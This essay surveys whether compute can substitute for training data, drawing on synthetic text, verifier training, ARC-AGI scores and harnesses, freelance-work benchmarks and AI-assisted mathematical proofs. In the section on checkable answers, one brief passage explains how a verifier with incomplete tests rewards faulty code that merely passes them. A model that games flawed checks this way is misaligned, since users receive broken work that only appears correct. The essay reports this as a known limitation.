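But a learned simulation is only as good as the recordings it was trained on. If they never show what happens when lava meets water, the simulation's prediction is a guess, and a million more hours of practice only make the program better at playing by rules that may be wrong. The program also needs a measure of success. Dreamer 4 got this from labels in the recordings that marked events such as finding a diamond.

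### Text that models write

Models can also write more text to train on. In 2025, researchers tested a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of documents on similar subjects in a collection, trains a model to write one document in each pair from the other, then uses that model to write new documents. Models trained on both the original and new documents got up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given.

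Rewriting the documents in the collection helps, even though it adds no information, because ordinary training does not extract everything from a text. A model learns how words within a document are related, but much less about how two documents can express the same idea, and rewriting makes that relation easier to learn. Kim and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, when a model trained on both the original text and text written by an equally large model outperformed that second model.

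Some useful training data contain no facts. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained language models on grids of cells that change according to simple rules, with a different random rule for each sequence. To predict the next state, a model has to infer the rule. Training on about 160 million tokens of this data made later training on ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It was also more useful than training on about 1.6 billion tokens of extra web text. Computers can produce such data in any quantity, which suggests that compute can supply some of what evolution may have given people.

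But artificial text cannot supply new facts about the world, as Rogers pointed out, and a model trained on it may also learn its mistakes. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping real text in the mixture. Banko and Brill's much simpler programs had eventually become worse as the share of machine-made labels grew.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel takes this as a sign of how much data matters. Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if progress came mainly from the details of how a laboratory trains its models, because rivals can copy data by questioning a public model but cannot copy those details. This is suggestive, but training methods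 also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a model's own attempts at tasks can provide another source of data, because a verifier (a program or rule that checks answers with little computation) can separate good attempts from bad ones. Training then reinforces the attempts that pass. Patel describes this as using compute to make synthetic data. Unlike simply rewriting old text, this process adds information about which attempts are right, and some of the correct solutions may be new.

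The model must succeed occasionally before it has anything to learn from. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. With 40 steps, it will succeed about once in a trillion. A billion times more computing power would let the model make a billion times more attempts, but this would add only 30 steps to the longest solution it could expect to find.

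If better judgement lets the model get each step right 90% of the time, the same increase in computing power adds almost 200 steps. Training on easier problems can raise the success rate enough to make harder ones solvable, so learning achieves much more than repeating the same attempts on a faster machine.

Patel says this is also why developers still buy so many worked examples from human experts. The examples raise the chance of success from almost zero to a level that more compute can improve. Where no program can check the result, experts also write the marking criteria. The companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year, which suggests that compute has not yet replaced it.

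A verifier can also check the wrong thing. If the tests for a program cover only positive numbers, training may reinforce code that fails on negative ones. With more attempts, the model is more likely to produce faulty code that passes the tests.

### Where computing power cannot produce the data

Each of these methods relies on something other than computing power to keep the new data correct.

| Method | What the machine produces | What keeps it correct | What it cannot provide |
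|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Games | Exact rules and a definite result | Practice with people whose behaviour no rule describes |
| Learned simulation | Imagined experience | Real experience of the same world | Reliable practice in situations unlike any it has seen |
| Synthetic text | New documents | The original text | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| Training with a verifier | Attempts at a problem | A cheap and reliable check | Good answers where success is hard to define |

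How far computing power can replace data depends on the field. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal et al., 2026) notes that researchers can calculate the properties of a crystal, but that one simulation may take hours on a supercomputer. In this field, more computing power produces more data, as long as the physics in the simulation is accurate. A machine a million times faster would do three hours of simulation in about a hundredth of a second.

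Drug discovery is different because chemists have to make and test compounds to get data. After decades of work, one of the largest public collections has between 1,500 and 450,000 labelled molecules for each task. A faster computer can suggest more compounds to test, but it does not make cells grow faster or shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

In such fields, computing power can get more from the data that exist. Satheesh and colleagues trained models of molecules, DNA and crystals using one method based on reading the same data many times. Their models matched ordinary models trained on up to 56 times as much data for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These gains are larger than the tenfold gain in the Slowrun contest, perhaps because developers of scientific models had put less effort into repeated training.

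## Learning unfamiliar tasks: evidence from the ARC tests and paid work

The amount of data a model needs for training would matter less if the trained model could learn new tasks as quickly as a person. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that intelligence should be defined as how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its experience.

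By this definition, we can't judge a system's intelligence by its skill alone. A developer with a lot of computing power can make a system highly skilled at many tasks known in advance, by generating enough practice or building in the solution. But then the system has had more experience or has more built-in knowledge. More computing power would count as more intelligence only if the system learned more from the same experience.

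The distinction between skill and intelligence matters most when a machine is given a new task that nobody has prepared it for. Chollet's tests try to create this situation.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain a closed outline, an outline with a gap, and a coloured dot. In the second grid, the dot's colour fills the closed outline, and the outline with the gap stays empty. The test-taker then gets a new grid with other shapes and colours and has to apply the rule to it. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

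Making language models larger hardly improved their ARC scores. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Searching through many possible solutions worked better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Ryan Greenblatt at 43% in June 2024, using a language model that wrote and refined thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle.

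In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its failures. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public puzzles, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked. Larger training runs alone had not achieved what reasoning about each puzzle did, and models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on this test in March 2026.

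Costs then fell. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that a system from the company Poetiq solved more than 40% of the puzzles for less than a cent each. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles require more steps and take people about five minutes each. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, and that the winner reached 91.25% with a system that can run offline.

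### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing changes while the player is thinking.

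Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games and keeps another 55 for its contest. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. They also aimed for levels that random play would complete less than once in 10,000 attempts. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning program learned which moves changed the screen and then explored as widely as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

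The score for each level depends on how many moves the machine needed compared with people:

level score = (human moves / machine moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, a machine that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of moves, so the first machine would have to stop after 50 and would score nothing. Later levels count for more in a game's total, and a level score can slightly exceed 100%.

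The score counts only moves that affect the game, and a machine can do any amount of calculation between them. The score therefore penalises brute-force trial and error, but not brute-force reasoning about what the machine has already seen. When the test came out, the four leading models listed in the paper scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

### What the human baseline measures

About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. So when ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, this doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players completed one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Across the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

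The human standard for the number of moves was also demanding at first. It came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize found that a lucky early choice could make this standard too strict on some levels, so it switched to the median player among those who completed the level. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

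The median still leaves out everyone who got stuck. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but the completion rates make the estimate plausible. Machine scores below 1% were still far below human performance, but a machine could match the average tester with a score well below 100%.

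### How much a model remembers between moves

OpenAI also criticised the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what earlier information the model can use. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record became too long. OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and summarised the older material. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

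ARC Prize defended its harness as a way to compare all models under the same conditions, but it now publishes results from two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one action to the next.

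The following scores are all from hidden games. The latest come from Faisal and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

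*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

### GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of the 99.9% run as $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, mostly for their time. At electricity prices, the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but the price of running a model also covers much more than electricity.

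The scoring rules imply that Astra completed every level in this run. Levels must be played in order, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The public games have 6 to 10 levels, so missing only the last one would take 18 to 29% off a game's score. If the hidden games are of similar length, even one such failure would lower the overall score by at least 0.3 percentage points. Astra lost only about 0.1 points, which must have come from using too many moves on some levels.

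With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. These counts include the moves spent finding out how a game works, so they measure learning as well as execution. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually needs about as few moves as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after machines could complete the games.

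Astra's notes suggest how it did this. In a game with mechanisms that lengthen, shorten and rotate, it recorded the length of each one, which control changed it, and the order of its planned changes. These notes form a small causal model, because they cover what would happen after moves Astra had not yet made. Marcus (2026), a critic of pure deep learning who has long argued that AI needs such symbolic models, called the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

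Astra's remaining weaknesses appeared mainly in the standard harness, where it lost more than a third of the possible score. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. More reasoning also cut the cost of the adapter runs, from $23,457 at "none" to $17,332 at maximum, presumably because a better plan saves moves.

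So computing power can reduce how much experience a machine needs within a task, provided the machine remembers what it has worked out. The games suit this approach because their rules involve no chance and their goals are clear. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

### Results with custom tools and on public games

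Developers can get much higher scores by adding tools of their own. In July 2026, a system called baseline1 scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. The best official score on hidden games was still 7.8% at the time. The system writes a program that simulates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Another system, Tycho, reached 100% later that month.

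These scores are weak evidence of general learning because developers could study the public games while building their tools. A program that replays human solutions also scores 100%. Researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a custom harness that let it search its history with code. Its score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, which only 2 of 14 people completed, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

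ARC Prize also gave Astra a setup for writing and running code. In the game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move. This shows that a model can build some of its own tools, but the human testers had no comparable help.

Contest entries also use custom tools, but ARC Prize scores them on hidden games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. An earlier Tufa Labs entry used a small open language model that treated each game as a programming problem. Developers specialised these systems for the test, so the scores reflect human design as well as the models' ability to learn. However, the systems worked on games their developers had never seen, which the Duke researchers' harness had not done reliably.

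### Paid freelance projects

Skill at small games may not carry over to work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The projects include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Clark, in *Import AI 464*, describes three of them:

- Replace the stone in a client's engagement ring with one of a different cut, and supply a new 3D model and realistic pictures.
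- Make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company to fit a supplied voice recording.
- Turn a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but agents still fell short of the professionals on most projects.

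GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the index, despite its nearly perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. The ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game is not enough for freelance work. An agent also has to use specialised software, judge how something looks, and notice its own mistakes without the feedback a game gives when a player loses.

### Better learning or more training data?

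Some of the progress on the earlier ARC tests probably came from training on similar puzzles. The tests represent colours as numbers, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green in its reasoning, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained the numbers. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training.

Hiding the test puzzles does not fully solve this problem. A model can write millions of similar puzzles and train on them, because a program can check its answers. A hidden puzzle may then closely resemble one the model has already practised. By Chollet's definition, this practice gives the model more experience but does not necessarily make it a more efficient learner.

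ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Its designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than separate solutions to each combined, in which case the games were probably too similar. But developers could still train models on thousands of invented games in the same format, and Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence. The rise came within months, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from training on invented games.

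The result would still be meaningful if Astra had practiced on similar games. People also rely on earlier experience, as Dubey's altered video game showed, and many of the human testers had presumably played video games before. Astra still had to work out each hidden game's rules from what happened when it moved, and it usually needed fewer moves than the median player who completed the level. This is good evidence against the claim that a system trained on huge amounts of data cannot learn something new from a small amount.

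This result does not show that Astra is more intelligent than a person by Chollet's 2019 definition, which also takes into account what a learner knew beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves during a game but not the vast amount of text, and perhaps practice, that Astra learned from before it. The large gap between Astra and people in that earlier learning could therefore remain even if the gap within a new game has closed.

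The Remote Labor Index cannot separate learning from preparation either. A model may improve because it adapts better to each client's request, or because its developer bought more examples of design and video work. The finished project matters more to an employer than the reason for the improvement, but the reason helps predict future progress. A model that depends on examples of each kind of work will improve only where developers can obtain them, while a better learner should also improve at jobs nobody prepared it for.

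## Whether scaled systems find explanations

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but people had written those rules. Deutsch's objection is about explanations that nobody has thought of yet. A prediction can be accurate without an explanation. Before Newton, astronomers could use Kepler's ellipses to predict where a planet would be a month later. Newton's law of gravity gives almost the same positions and also covers cases that nobody has seen. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the law implies that the Earth would swing inwards and complete each orbit in about 141 days.

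### A model that learned the orbits but not gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether training on orbits leads from the first kind of knowledge to the second. They trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on up to 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were highly accurate.

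To find out what the model had learned, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. The test relies on the idea that a learner's existing assumptions shape how it generalises from a few examples. If the model had organised its knowledge around gravity, it should predict the forces correctly after very little extra training.

This model did not recover Newton's law, under which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's force predictions, and the program found a nonsensical one. They concluded that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a model has found the mechanism. Failing to find the mechanism matters in practice, because models that did better on such tests also learned related new tasks better.

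More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the predictions were already so good that training had almost no error left to correct.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the way the model was trained. The researchers kept an ordinary transformer but made three changes:

- The model gave positions as continuous numbers, not as separate tokens, so it no longer had to learn which positions were close together.
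- The researchers added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors in the model's own predictions would not build up.
- The model could look back only at the most recent positions.

The first two changes produced a model that fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With the third, the model developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. A simple formula shows why a short memory can help:

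next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves from 100 to 110 along a line in one step, it will reach 120 in the next if no force acts on it. If it reaches only 119, gravity has held it back by 1. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the ellipse without working out this difference. If it is given only the last two positions, it has too little of the curve to extend, so it must learn how strongly gravity pulls at each place.

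Training on prediction can therefore lead to a force law. But 20 billion tokens had not been enough to produce one, whereas a few changes to the training were, as supporters of better algorithms would expect. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for, and someone studying an unexplained phenomenon would not know which restriction to impose. A program could still try many restrictions and keep those whose predictions hold when conditions change.

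### Models trained on texts from before a discovery

Felin and Holweg's argument about flight suggests another experiment, training a model only on texts from before a discovery to see whether it makes the discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models that could be used for this experiment, with training texts that end between 1875 and 1930. One of them, GPT-1900, should contain no information about relativity.

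The comparison measures loss in bits per byte of text. TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff, has a loss of 1.24 on text from before then and 1.60 on later text, an increase of 30%. The increase is 42% for a version of Llama 3.1 with a 2023 cutoff. But predicting later text is a different skill from making a discovery, since a 1920 newspaper contains new names and fashions as well as new physics.

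A proper test would also need a much stronger model. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and, going by its file name, was trained on 22 billion tokens. Its training took about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 7,000 times less than Kimi K2's. If GPT-1900 failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about large systems. Open problems can be used to test even the newest models, because no training text contains the answer.

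### The equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it an infinite speed after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force pushes it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that equals about a century of work by a single agent.

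The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs for several related equations at about the same time, with significant help from AI. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Terence Tao (2026) notes that they built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy, as Tao explains it, starts with a known flow and adds a small, local, rapidly varying ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next, finer ripple takes over. The ripples barely affect the larger flow, which makes each stage easier to control. Earlier versions of the strategy needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth.

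Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up this method after hearing about the unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denies the allegations.

For the related equations, at least, people can explain in a few sentences why the fluid blows up, and people came up with the core of that explanation. AI helped extend the method further than they had managed.

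On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, again made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof followed one of the routes experts had expected. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close by. Tao thinks the general strategy is clear, although the paper still needs work before it is easy to read.

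### The manuscripts of October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

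A single prompt can still set off a very large amount of computation, because the model may try many approaches before it answers. But it gives a person little chance to steer the model towards the right idea, which Alpöge and Buckmaster could do. In this respect, the October results are better evidence of what the model can do alone.

The total is a poor measure of how deep the results are. Binder (2026) argues in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that we need to weight problems by importance, since some have motivated whole subfields and others are obscure.

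On the same day, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that the proof uses many ideas that people had "toyed with". He suggested that they may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. By his account, the combination was new. Many human discoveries, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane, also combined existing ideas in a new way.

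### A conjecture about quantum computers

People sometimes supply much of the explanation when they state the problem. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, another computer scientist, asked whether quantum computers can have an exponential advantage when the input is random and has no useful structure. They reduced this to a conjecture about low-degree polynomials with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies noticeably over random inputs, at least one input bit must noticeably influence it.

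The probability that a quantum program answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, and its degree is low if the program reads its input only a few times. An ordinary computer could therefore estimate what the quantum program would answer on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the rest hardly affect the answer. People already knew this argument, so the proof only had to establish the claim about polynomials.

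That was still hard. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls working on the underlying question in about 1999. The mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein later announced a proof but retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step.

The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026, on the third day of a run. The system used a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson reported that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that human experts had read and understood the proof. In this case, a machine supplied the missing part of an explanation, and people could soon follow it.

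### How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the example of the primes below a million. There are 78,498 of them, while a formula that goes back to Gauss gives about 78,627. The hypothesis implies a limit on such errors, which is about 550 at a million and grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the errors, and proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

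In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company did not expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

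*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes the proof as a descendant of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because they involve something like differentiation.

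Alpöge had found a simpler problem in which two ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards the corresponding problem for primes. This led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as one repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude made tens of contributions like it.

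*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. A zero off the line would make the errors in counting primes too large. If its position were 0.6 instead of 0.5, for example, the errors for numbers near 10²⁰ would reach roughly 10¹² instead of 10¹⁰. The hard estimate limits certain sums over primes to only slightly above the square root, throughout very long ranges of numbers. This rules out the larger errors, and therefore any zero to the right of the line. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

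Mathematicians can therefore see how the hypothesis follows from the ceiling, but seeing why the ceiling holds is much harder. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared twelve days after the proof came out, gives a short derivation of the easier part. Holtz notes that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound on which the rest depends.

### Wide search or a new idea?

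In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. In Zador's view, the search must be both wide and deep, and only a machine trained on the literature of every field can search all the fields at once.

Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the other four, three of which were human proofs. It also had the highest share of links between fields, at 29%. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that a program sorted the steps, largely by the names of files and results.

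The map supports the claim that the proof is broad, but it does not show that Claude found it by brute force. According to Datta, one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. With only two options at each line, a search would have more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Claude must have been good at picking out promising arguments, as AlphaGo was with moves. The suggestion of √*X* lifts, made by analogy with a different problem, also looks more like a conjecture in Deutsch's sense than a step in an exhaustive search.

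We do not know how much computing power supported this judgement. *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the personal blog Grey Enlightenment, notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used. Without that figure or a count of failed attempts, we cannot say how efficient the search was.

Experts do not yet agree on how new the mathematics is. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador's count of links fits the second. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early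 to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

### Whether people now know why it is true

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far given mathematicians little idea why it is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it.

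Claude wrote an explanation in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to release it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, has compared such successes to strip-mining, because they take the results and leave the landscape barren.

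This complaint supports Chomsky's distinction between getting an answer and understanding it, but it is partly about presentation, which is already improving. Compression removed more than 99% of the proof's lines in a little over a week, so its idea can evidently be expressed in far less code than the original used. Other proofs found with AI, such as that of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, did not have this problem.

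Deutsch would also ask how far the idea reaches beyond the problem it was made for. Alpöge says the method extended easily to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to the zeta function, and Lean has checked that proof too. If the search had only stumbled on a trick for one function, the method probably would not have extended this way. But the functions in this family are all closely related, so it is still unclear whether the ideas will help in other areas of mathematics.

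### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, until the researchers realised that the model had found errors in the human solutions.

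The results show that Astra can work out what an explanation implies, even for problems whose answers it could not have read. This is more than the pattern matching critics describe, because a model that only imitated the usual solutions would have repeated the experts' mistakes. But the calculations were well defined, and a physicist had already chosen the theory and the question, so the test does not show whether Astra could have proposed the theories.

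### Choosing what to test

Felin and Holweg see choosing which evidence to look for as a human strength. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. This separates the choice of experiment from coding speed.

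Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. If the best attempt needed 100 hours of chip time to reach a result, the model would need about 43. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best attempts less than four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score.

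Opus 5.5 learned more than the experts did from each unit of computing power used in experiments, which is a form of data efficiency. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that machines can only make up for poor experiments by running more of them. However, the measure excludes the computing power the model uses to think about the experiments. As in ARC-AGI-3, a machine can get by with less experience by thinking more. It can also draw on far more published research than any expert has read.

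AI research may be an especially favourable field for this because experiments on small models are quick, results are numerical, and the training text contains many papers about similar work. In biology, a result can take months, and the experimenter may not know whether the cells were contaminated, so the same advantage may not appear there. But an experimenter who needs fewer attempts would be especially valuable where each attempt is slow.

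### The problems that people had already posed

Defenders of human explanation can reply that proofs are a special case because Lean can check them. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is much more impressed by the Riemann proof but accepts a version of this limit. He expects the methods to generalise to anything that people can definitely test.

Mathematicians trust the proofs because a checker has verified them, and the checker also helps to train the models that write them. But it does not supply the ideas, because it can only reject a bad idea after someone or something has proposed it. Mathematicians have had the same rules of logic for over a century, and Lean for over a decade, without finding these proofs.

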